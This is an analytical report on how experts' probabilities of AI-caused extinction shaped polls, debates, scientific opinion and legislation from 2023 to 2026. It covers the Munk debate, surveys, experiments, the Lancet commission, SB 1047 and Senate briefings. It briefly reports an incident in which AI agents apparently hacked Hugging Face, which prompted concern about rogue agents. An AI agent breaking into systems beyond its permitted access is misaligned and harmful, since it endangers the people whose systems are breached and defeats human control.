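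Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Afterwards, the organisers' final count was 64% to 36%, so they declared LeCun and Mitchell the winners by three points. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that the organisers had first shown 61% to 39%. The voting system had broken down at the end of the evening, so they had to collect the second vote by email.

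A three-point shift is therefore very weak evidence of persuasion, because a small difference in response rates between the two sides could have produced all of it. Suppose 1,000 people had voted beforehand, 670 of them for the motion, and none had changed their minds. If 70% of the supporters and 80% of the opponents answered the email, the second vote would be 469 to 264, or 64% in favour, down from 67%.

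The shift also doesn't show how many people changed their minds, because the votes measure only the net change. Munk Debates (2023) repeated a report in The Hub that only 3% of the audience had changed their minds. But support would have fallen by the same three points if 230 of the 1,000 had switched, 130 against the motion and 100 towards it. Before the debate, 92% said they were willing to change their minds, so a lot of movement in both directions is possible.

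Even a reliable vote could not have shown how stating a probability affected the audience. Someone who saw a 1% chance of extinction and someone who saw a 50% chance could both have voted for the motion. According to Von Wendt, Tegmark put the risk above 10%, LeCun compared it to an asteroid strike, and Mitchell declined to give a number. Each speaker made many other arguments, which could also have changed votes. An audience that chooses to attend a debate about AI is also not a representative sample of the public.

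Von Wendt's summary table originally gave 10 to 50% as Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe. A commenter who was evidently Bengio asked for a correction. The figure was for the probability of superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands days earlier among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety.

The other example is LeCun's comparison of AI catastrophe to an asteroid strike. Tegmark apparently put the chance of such a strike at 1 in 100 million, which is about right for a single year but not for a century. Comparing that figure with a probability of AI catastrophe this century would make LeCun seem a hundred times more confident than his comparison implies.

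### Polls before and after September

In October 2025, YouGov, polling for Yahoo News, asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters the following summer. After the September warnings, the London firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the results. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed two weeks later.

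| Date | Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo News | "Somewhat" or "very" likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Public First for Politico | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| 30 September 2026 (published) | Quinnipiac | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

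The pollsters asked different questions, and one of them surveyed voters rather than all adults, so these results don't show that belief in AI extinction halved by early summer and then more than doubled by September. The two polls taken before the warnings already differed by 26 points, so the 10-point difference between October 2025 and September 2026 can't show that the warnings had an effect.

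Quinnipiac offers a better comparison because it asked in all three of its AI polls whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. At the end of September, three weeks after Coxon's resignation, it was 53%. Public opinion had become more negative before the famous percentage appeared, and it barely changed afterwards. However, a person might become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make daily life worse, so this is only indirect evidence of the warning's effect.

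YouGov also found that more Americans were worried about AI ending the human race later in 2025 than in March of that year. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

Hinton and Bengio stated their percentages publicly, so conservatives should also have become more worried if the numbers alone had driven concern. Party loyalty probably explains part of the difference, since President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction. The two groups may also get different news. The gap remained after Coxon's resignation. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very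 serious in a poll on 18–21 September.

The British evidence is similar. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing worry in the week of the warnings. But in an earlier YouGov poll, 75% of Britons had already said they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, so there was little room for that share to grow.

### What people meant by their answers

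Some reporters exaggerated the polls, just as others had exaggerated the estimates. In the Politico poll, 17% called it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) counted all three groups as fearful. Landymore (2026) went further in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Only 37% had chosen one of the two strongest answers, and people who see a moderate risk may not be terrified.

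The answers also suggest that many people had not simply adopted an expert's number. Neither Hinton's public estimate of 10 to 20% nor Hubinger's figure gives much reason to call the destruction of humanity almost certain. The 17% who did so were either far more pessimistic than the scientists in the news or were using the answer to express strong disapproval of AI.

People can also believe in a terrible risk without doing much about it. In Jain's survey, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% of all voters listed AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, left AI off their list. The phrase "don't care" in Jain's headline is a little unfair to them, because a voter can care about extinction and still put the cost of living and health care first, particularly if no candidate seems able to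 do anything about AI.

After the warnings, many people wanted companies to go more slowly. In the Politico poll, 48% said AI was good enough and development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac found that 47% favoured slowing down and 30% favoured stopping until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. These views fit a belief that the danger is real but not overwhelming, though people might want a slowdown for other reasons. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, up from 73% a year earlier.

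Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet in the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction were sincere, and only 26% called the warnings marketing. People may find a warning more convincing when it seems to go against the speaker's interests. That would make Hubinger's warnings more convincing, since his employer sells AI, but the effect is less clear for Hinton and Bengio, who have no AI product to sell.

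### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Critics of Hinton and Bengio often argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

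The researchers showed each participant five headlines with short introductions, all about either the existential risks, the immediate harms or the benefits of AI. A control group saw none. The headlines came from real articles, and ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

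Headlines about extinction modestly raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Even after reading these headlines, participants considered immediate harms more likely than such a catastrophe.

The results on distraction are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as critics would predict. But the researchers had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so about three or four would have passed the usual 5% test by chance even if none of the predicted effects existed. After a correction for this, the result narrowly missed significance. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, and in the first,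 extinction headlines slightly increased people's belief that AI could cause immediate harms.

This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people forget about bias or misinformation. It doesn't show whether years of coverage have led newspapers to print less about other subjects, because the participants answered right after reading the headlines and didn't have to choose which articles to print.

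People can also be concerned without acting. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see how the danger relates to their own lives. When they tested messages, they found that people were more concerned about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Some of them work for campaign groups, so they have experience of what prompts people to act but also an interest in defending their strategy. Their argument fits Jain's survey, in which people who expected extinction rarely made AI a priority.

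### Does admitting uncertainty cost a scientist trust?

Scientists might lose the public's trust if they give a number and admit that they are unsure of it. Research on statistics suggests that the form of the admission matters. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 1,122 people a short text containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the United Kingdom. One group saw only the figure. Another also saw a range from minimum to maximum, and a third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Higher scores mean more trust:

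| Text | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a vague caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on trust in the number or the people behind it, while the vague caveat reduced trust in both. When the researchers repeated the test, the caveat again reduced trust in the number, but not in the people behind it.

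*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result for 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10 to 34%. The range may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but it didn't affect trust in the source. In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, a range had similarly little effect on trust in projections of future deaths. The second study is closer to Hinton's situation because he is also making a claim about the future.

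Other studies are less reassuring. Kerr and colleagues cite one in which people who saw a range for future Covid-19 deaths reported less trust in scientists than those who saw a single number. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, reports that between 25 and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8 and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence.

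Hinton gives both a range, "10 to 20%", and a vague caveat, "wild guess". These studies suggest that the range does little harm to trust in him, but the caveat may reduce it somewhat. An editor who cuts "wild guess" may therefore make the estimate sound more trustworthy than Hinton thinks it is.

But the comparison is limited. Unemployment figures and hospital rates come from data, so a range shows how precise the measurement is. Hinton's range describes only his judgement, and people might react differently if they knew that. The experiments also don't show whether Bengio gains or loses trust by giving no number, because participants who read the vague caveat still saw a figure, and Bengio's recent warnings don't contain one.

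### The number, the speaker and the news

The polls can't separate the effect of Hubinger's 10% from the effect of other events around the same time. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and more details came out in the week of the Politico poll. Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for slower development. A researcher had quit his job. Any of these could have frightened people who never heard a percentage. Hubinger's position at Anthropic may also have mattered more than his figure, since few reporters would have covered the same estimate from an unknown engineer.

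Researchers could use a survey experiment to separate the effect of the number from the effect of the speaker. They could give half the participants a warning that contains "10%" and the other half the same warning with "a real chance" instead. Within each half, they could attribute the warning to either a Nobel laureate or an unnamed engineer, and they could add LeCun's dismissal for some participants to see whether visible disagreement weakens the effect. With 4,800 participants, as in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference between the two wordings of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. By comparison, the vague caveat in the first experiment by van der Bles and colleagues lowered trust in the number by about three quarters of a standard deviation. Researchers can't assign hacking incidents at random, but they could repeat the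 experiment after the next incident to see whether people respond differently to the same percentage.

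## How did the numbers affect AI risk's standing among scientists and lawmakers?

Scientists and officials began to take extinction claims seriously in spring 2023, apparently before Hinton or Bengio had given a percentage in public, so the two men's reputations probably mattered more than their estimates. Lawmakers have since heard a good deal from both, but mostly about deadlines, testing and precaution. When a Lancet commission put AI among the threats that could end humanity, in October 2026, it took its percentages from a forecasting tournament rather than from Hinton or Bengio. Opponents of regulation used the scientists' disagreement most openly in 2024, when they argued against California's SB 1047.

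### Before 2023

When *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* came out in 2020, its writers knew of no other technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. The paper added that computer scientists did not usually write about the harm new technologies might do, and that much existing thought about existential risk was informal or non-technical. Even ARCHES said that its main aim was not to show that such a catastrophe was likely.

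People who did worry about AI risk had mostly built their own institutions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by working outside academia they avoided its problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, date this community from the early 2000s. They attribute part of its rise to the large sums that Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, committed to effective altruism and related causes in 2022. His cryptocurrency exchange soon went bankrupt, but within a year policymakers in America and Europe were turning to the community for advice.

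Many researchers believed in the danger even when the subject had low standing. The median estimate in AI Impacts' survey was 5% in 2022, before Hinton and Bengio spoke out, and it was still 5% afterward. Hinton and Bengio probably changed what researchers were willing to discuss in public more than what researchers believed.

### Names before numbers

Hinton left Google on 1 May 2023 without giving a percentage. Two weeks later Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and attend to the harms AI was already causing. At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, also without a percentage. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, count more than 100 AI professors among the signatories. Bengio gave his estimate of 20% in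 July, and Hinton gave his of 10% later in the year.

Both the acceptance and the backlash began without a number from either laureate. Other people's estimates, including the 2022 survey's, were already public and may still have contributed. But the critics objected to the subject and its urgency, and would have raised the same objections to a warning that included a percentage.

A number might have helped in one case. The day after the statement appeared, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) compared the danger with a continuing pandemic and a war that had made nuclear conflict an imminent threat. It argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. A probability and a date would have been the most direct answer. The statement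 gave neither, so readers couldn't tell whether the signatories feared the next model or one several decades away.

The Conversation's *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks* raised another objection that summer. It called superintelligence even more speculative than general AI, and compared people trying to understand it to an ant trying to understand people. If that is right, nobody can justify either an estimate of 20% or confidence that such a machine would be harmless.

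### *Nature* and its critics

In late June 2023 the editors of *Nature*, one of the world's leading scientific journals, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. They concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". This seriously damaged the standing of claims about existential risk, because editors at such journals help decide what counts as a scientific question.

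Huw Price and Matthew Connelly published a reply, *Nature and the Machines* (2023), within a month. Both had a stake in the debate because Price was a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Connelly was its director at the time. They pointed out that people can worry about two things at once. Later experiments mostly support them, having found little sign that extinction headlines distract readers from present harms.

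Price and Connelly are the clearest example of academics who gave the standing of the scientists warning about AI as their reason for taking the danger seriously. Their main argument was that people facing a new risk should listen to the experts, and that those giving the warning included some of the field's leading scientists, who were "not fringe figures". Price and Connelly did not cite a probability from Hinton, Bengio or anyone else.

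Price and Connelly also drew on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that people must consider the consequences of being wrong. An emergency room tests many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one person with a failing heart would be much worse. By the same reasoning, *Nature*'s editors needed very strong evidence before dismissing a danger to eight billion people, and Price and Connelly thought the editors couldn't possibly have it.

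This argument needs a threshold, so they took commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. Hinton's 10% estimate is a million times higher. Even LeCun's claim that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity would not be enough to meet the limit if the asteroid risk is about one in a million per century.

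But a flight lasts a few hours, and Price and Connelly didn't say what period of AI development corresponds to one flight. If the limit applies to each year, it allows a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per century, and LeCun's figure is well below that. Hinton's and Bengio's figures exceed the limit either way. The exact estimate is almost irrelevant under a standard this strict, though hardly any government applies it to nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens.

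### How a community comes to agree

Ahmed and colleagues criticized how the people who worry about AI catastrophe reach their conclusions. They argued that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined how this community produces knowledge through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In these areas, recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might find the forums, choose a career on their advice, take a job building language models, and then read safety papers on the same forums.

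On this account, forecasts of AI catastrophe are partly a product of the group that makes them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) also cites the study's claims that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that a relatively small group has outsized influence on policy. As a remedy, the paper proposes a code of conduct requiring researchers to document their claims so that outsiders could check and challenge them.

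Ten people who learned their estimates from one another provide much less evidence than ten who worked separately, although the way a belief spreads doesn't show whether it is true. This criticism applies less to Hinton and Bengio than to Evan Hubinger, because they made their reputations in deep learning before they joined the argument about extinction. That is surely one reason their names carried weight with other scientists. But Hinton's public figure combines his own estimate with other people's, so it may partly reflect the opinions of Hubinger's community.

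### Gary Marcus in 2026

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, often criticises AI companies and wants governments to regulate them, so it is hard to accuse him of defending the industry. In June 2023 he told AFP that the existential threats might be "overblown" (*Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, The Star, 2023).

Marcus (2026) returned to the subject two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted him as a witness to what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic believe. But he saw less reason to trust them on how the world works outside their technical field, including how wars work, which matters because they are imagining a war between humans and machines.

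Marcus expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, but he objects to the step from a superintelligent machine with a motive to the death of every human. He says he has never seen anyone who makes this argument explain that step with any sophistication. Hinton tends to give 10 to 20% for both takeover and extinction. Someone who accepted Marcus' objection could keep the takeover figure but would have to lower the extinction figure.

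Marcus's title rejects a claim that is easier to rebut than Hubinger's forecast. Hubinger had put the chance at more than 10% within ten years, so even by his own estimate humanity could very well survive. Marcus thinks the real chance is far lower, but he writes "not going to" without saying how low it is.

Marcus also thinks a decade of talk about extinction has made the AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions each time somebody says that AI will kill everyone. Companies did raise enormous sums while their leaders gave warnings, but their products were also improving quickly, which would have attracted investors anyway. LeCun, who agrees with Marcus about extinction, calls the same warnings terrible marketing.

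### The Lancet commission

The strongest sign of acceptance came from medicine. On 11 October 2026, at the World Health Summit in Berlin, a *Lancet* commission presented a report on threats to health this century. Anderson's *Is The World Ending?* (2026) says the report lists 17 threats and gives only two of them a "non-zero risk of human extinction" before 2100: nuclear war followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI, for instance to build biological weapons. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) quotes the report's finding that the likelihood of both "remains low".

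The commission had no past cases to work from, so, as Anderson reports, it used estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, where superforecasters put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.4% and AI specialists put it at 3%. Those estimates predate ChatGPT and cover more than the commission's category, which is people using AI to do harm. They also include extinction caused by a machine acting against human wishes.

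That difference limits what Hinton and Bengio can use the report to claim. A leading medical journal's commission now accepts that AI could end humanity, but LeCun could accept the route it describes without changing his mind about machines that want power. The commission also left asteroids off its list because it considered them too unlikely to matter before 2100, whereas LeCun has reportedly ranked asteroids as a greater danger than AI.

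Putting a number on AI risk also let the report compare it with other threats. The commission measured every threat in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, the years of healthy life people lose to illness, disability and early death. 凤凰网 gives the loss from malicious AI up to 2100 as about 10.4 billion DALYs and the loss from nuclear conflict as about 9.35 billion. Covid-19 led to the loss of roughly 500 million.

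The commission's figure of 10.4 billion DALYs looks like a loss weighted by its probability, possibly the AI specialists' 3%. If everybody died, eight billion people losing 40 years each would come to 320 billion DALYs, and the commission's figure is about 3% of that. If the commission did calculate it this way, the superforecasters' 0.4% would have given about 1.3 billion, barely above the one billion needed to get on the list. The choice between the two groups of forecasters would then decide whether malicious AI ranks above nuclear war or near the bottom of the list.

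The commission needed some probability of extinction to put it on the same scale as obesity. But precise figures are easy to misread. 凤凰网 took the ranking to mean that AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity, though an expected loss can also be larger because the outcome would be worse.

### Probabilities in front of lawmakers

| Occasion | Probability | Use of scientists' disagreement |
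|---|---|---|
| Bengio's Senate testimony, July 2023 | None for catastrophe in his written statement | Not a prominent argument |
| Senate forum, December 2023 | Chuck Schumer asked everyone for a p(doom) | Answers varied widely; one sceptic argued from a past false alarm |
| SB 1047, 2024 | None in Hinton and Bengio's letter | LeCun and Nancy Pelosi both cited other experts' views |
| Hinton's Senate briefing, 16 September 2026 | None in his reported remarks afterwards | No clear example |
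| Daniel Kokotajlo's testimony, 30 September 2026 | About 50% for automated AI research by the end of 2028 | No clear example |

Bengio testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in July 2023, about ten days after ABC published his 20% estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe. In his written statement, he left out that figure and focused on timing, warning that human-level AI might be a few years or a couple of decades away. About six weeks later, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democrat and the Republican who led the hearing, proposed a licensing system for advanced AI. They were already interested in regulation, so his testimony may not have prompted the proposal, but they evidently didn't need a probability of catastrophe to make it.

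That December Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a closed forum on what he called doomsday scenarios. Bengio took part, according to the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. Schumer began by asking everyone in the room for their p(doom). Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) quotes a participant who found it "kind of surreal", and reports that people gave widely varying answers or declined to give one.

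This is the clearest case of a senior lawmaker asking for the number, but Schumer learned little from it. Nobody seems to have first specified the event or the time period, so even participants who agreed about the risk could have given different answers. Schumer told reporters that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected. Schumer (2023), *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, gives the first point of agreement in words rather than as a probability, saying that AI promises a great deal but, left unchecked, poses "both immediate and long-term risks". A participant who put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and another who put it at 50% could both accept that statement.

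According to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*, Todd Young, a Republican who helped run the forum, warned that it would be easy to sort the risk into "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level". Giving a probability is one way to avoid choosing between the two, provided that people are answering the same question.

Sceptics at the forum could make their case without citing the spread of estimates. ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, compared fears of godlike AI with the old fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole in its *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). Physicists had "indulged the fantasy", it said, and the laboratory still has to answer questions about it on its website. This is a fair example of experts lending credibility to a danger that didn't materialise. But physicists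 could rule that danger out because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years, whereas AI researchers have no comparable record.

### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The legislature defined these harms without giving a probability, but a court might eventually have needed a rough one, because American judges have sometimes decided what care is reasonable by comparing cost with expected loss, as in the precautionary rule.

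Hinton, Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig supported the bill in an open letter in August 2024. They wrote that the risks were uncertain in nature and timing but probable enough to make safety testing necessary. They appealed to their own expertise and gave no percentage, although Hinton had given METR his estimate of 10 to 20% two months earlier.

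LeCun attacked the bill on X, writing that it rested on an illusion of existential risk that a few think tanks promoted and the vast majority of researchers dismissed as nonsense, or at least as premature. An anonymous survey of researchers is useful evidence against his claim about what they think. The median respondent put the risk at 5%, which is hard to reconcile with dismissing it as nonsense, though calling it premature is defensible.

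Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and cited Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist who opposed it. A politician who disliked the bill could cite a distinguished expert against Hinton and Bengio, the two laureates who supported it. Hinton and Bengio might have gained little by stating a probability of catastrophe, because Pelosi could still have cited Li's judgement in response.

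The disagreement probably made a veto easier to defend, but Governor Gavin Newsom gave other reasons when he vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest models and ignored whether people were using them in risky settings. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans. Like the vetoed bill, SB 53 doesn't include a p(doom). It defines a catastrophic risk partly by size, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

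### Washington in September 2026

Hubinger's percentage reached Washington. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described p(doom) as suddenly a "gut-level question" for lawmakers and millions of other people. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). He was also arranging a private briefing for senators of both parties. Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) lists the speakers as Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face hack. None of the three shares LeCun's scepticism.

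The briefing took place on 16 September, a week after Hinton told *Newsnight* that 10% was not unreasonable. Afterwards he told reporters that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures. He later told *The Atlantic*, Ma reports, that the senators had been receptive to a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, which makes drug companies show that a medicine is safe. He wanted independent evaluators to test AI models in a similar way, and described regulation as a steering wheel rather than a brake.

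By Hinton's account, then, an analogy worked on the senators. It may have worked because it shifts the burden of proof. A drug company must provide evidence that a drug is safe before selling it, and the regulator doesn't first have to prove a 10% chance of disaster. Senators could support testing without deciding whether to believe Hinton or LeCun.

Two weeks later Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, did give a Senate subcommittee a probability. In Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he guesses there is about a 50% chance that AI companies will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. His guess is no better grounded than a p(doom), but senators can find out in two years whether this happened, and they know from the date how long they have to act.

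Congress still didn't act quickly. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, saw almost no chance of action before the November midterm elections. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate, though perhaps not soon. The main obstacle seems to have been disagreement about the remedy, which people can have whatever they think of the laureates' dispute. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson preferred a "partnership" with the companies, and that Democrats, safety groups and Anthropic feared a Senate proposal would let the industry police itself.

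### Does disagreement justify waiting?

*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to the argument for waiting by using the three laureates as an example. Two are outspoken about the danger and one dismisses it. It argues that experts in a mature field would not disagree so much about how a machine behaves. Confusion among physicists about the basic properties of matter was once reassuring, because nobody could build an atomic bomb without understanding those properties. The page considers the confusion about AI worrying because companies can build more powerful systems without understanding how they work.

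This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a split among experts makes the risk small. If a minister considers Hinton and LeCun equally credible, and takes their estimates as 10% and zero, the average is 5%, which is hardly a reason to do nothing. But as the page itself says, the reply doesn't show that the risk is high. The claim that the dismissive scientists offer little counterargument is also unfair, since LeCun has published a design for the safer machine he has in mind.

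Disagreement among scientists gives lawmakers a better reason to choose measures carefully. Independent testing would be useful whether Hinton or LeCun is right. A ban on superintelligence backed by prison sentences is much harder to justify to someone who finds the two equally convincing.

### A basis for policy, or opinion presented as measurement?

The percentages made the danger easier to discuss as policy. Axios imagined Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Regulators would clearly not allow such an aircraft, and the phrase "a serious risk" would not have made the comparison as plain. The Lancet commission needed probabilities to compare AI with other threats, and a lawmaker deciding how much to spend on safety needs at least a rough estimate.

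But the Boeing comparison also presents Hubinger's guess as if it were an engineer's finding. Axios explains that people inside a lab may use 10% to mean that they are very uncertain, while people outside hear a safety warning. Weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, many people called Hubinger's post a blunder or an attempt to market the company through fear. In November, Shermer (2026) introduced an interview with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* by asking where "those precise-sounding estimates" come from. Hinton and Bengio can cite only their own judgement as the source of theirs.

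On this evidence, percentages helped the risk's standing most when an institution collected them under stated rules, as in the tournament, and least when Schumer asked a room of people to say theirs aloud. Individual scientists seem to have persuaded officials mainly through their reputations and proposals. The evidence is thin, though, because officials rarely explain what changed their minds and the senators heard Hinton in private.

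Price and Connelly use the space shuttle as a warning about ignoring engineers, but it is also a case where asking for numbers was useful. After the *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Both groups had been willing to call the shuttle safe enough to fly, and their thousandfold disagreement became clear when they gave numbers. The fleet flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, close to the engineers' estimate.
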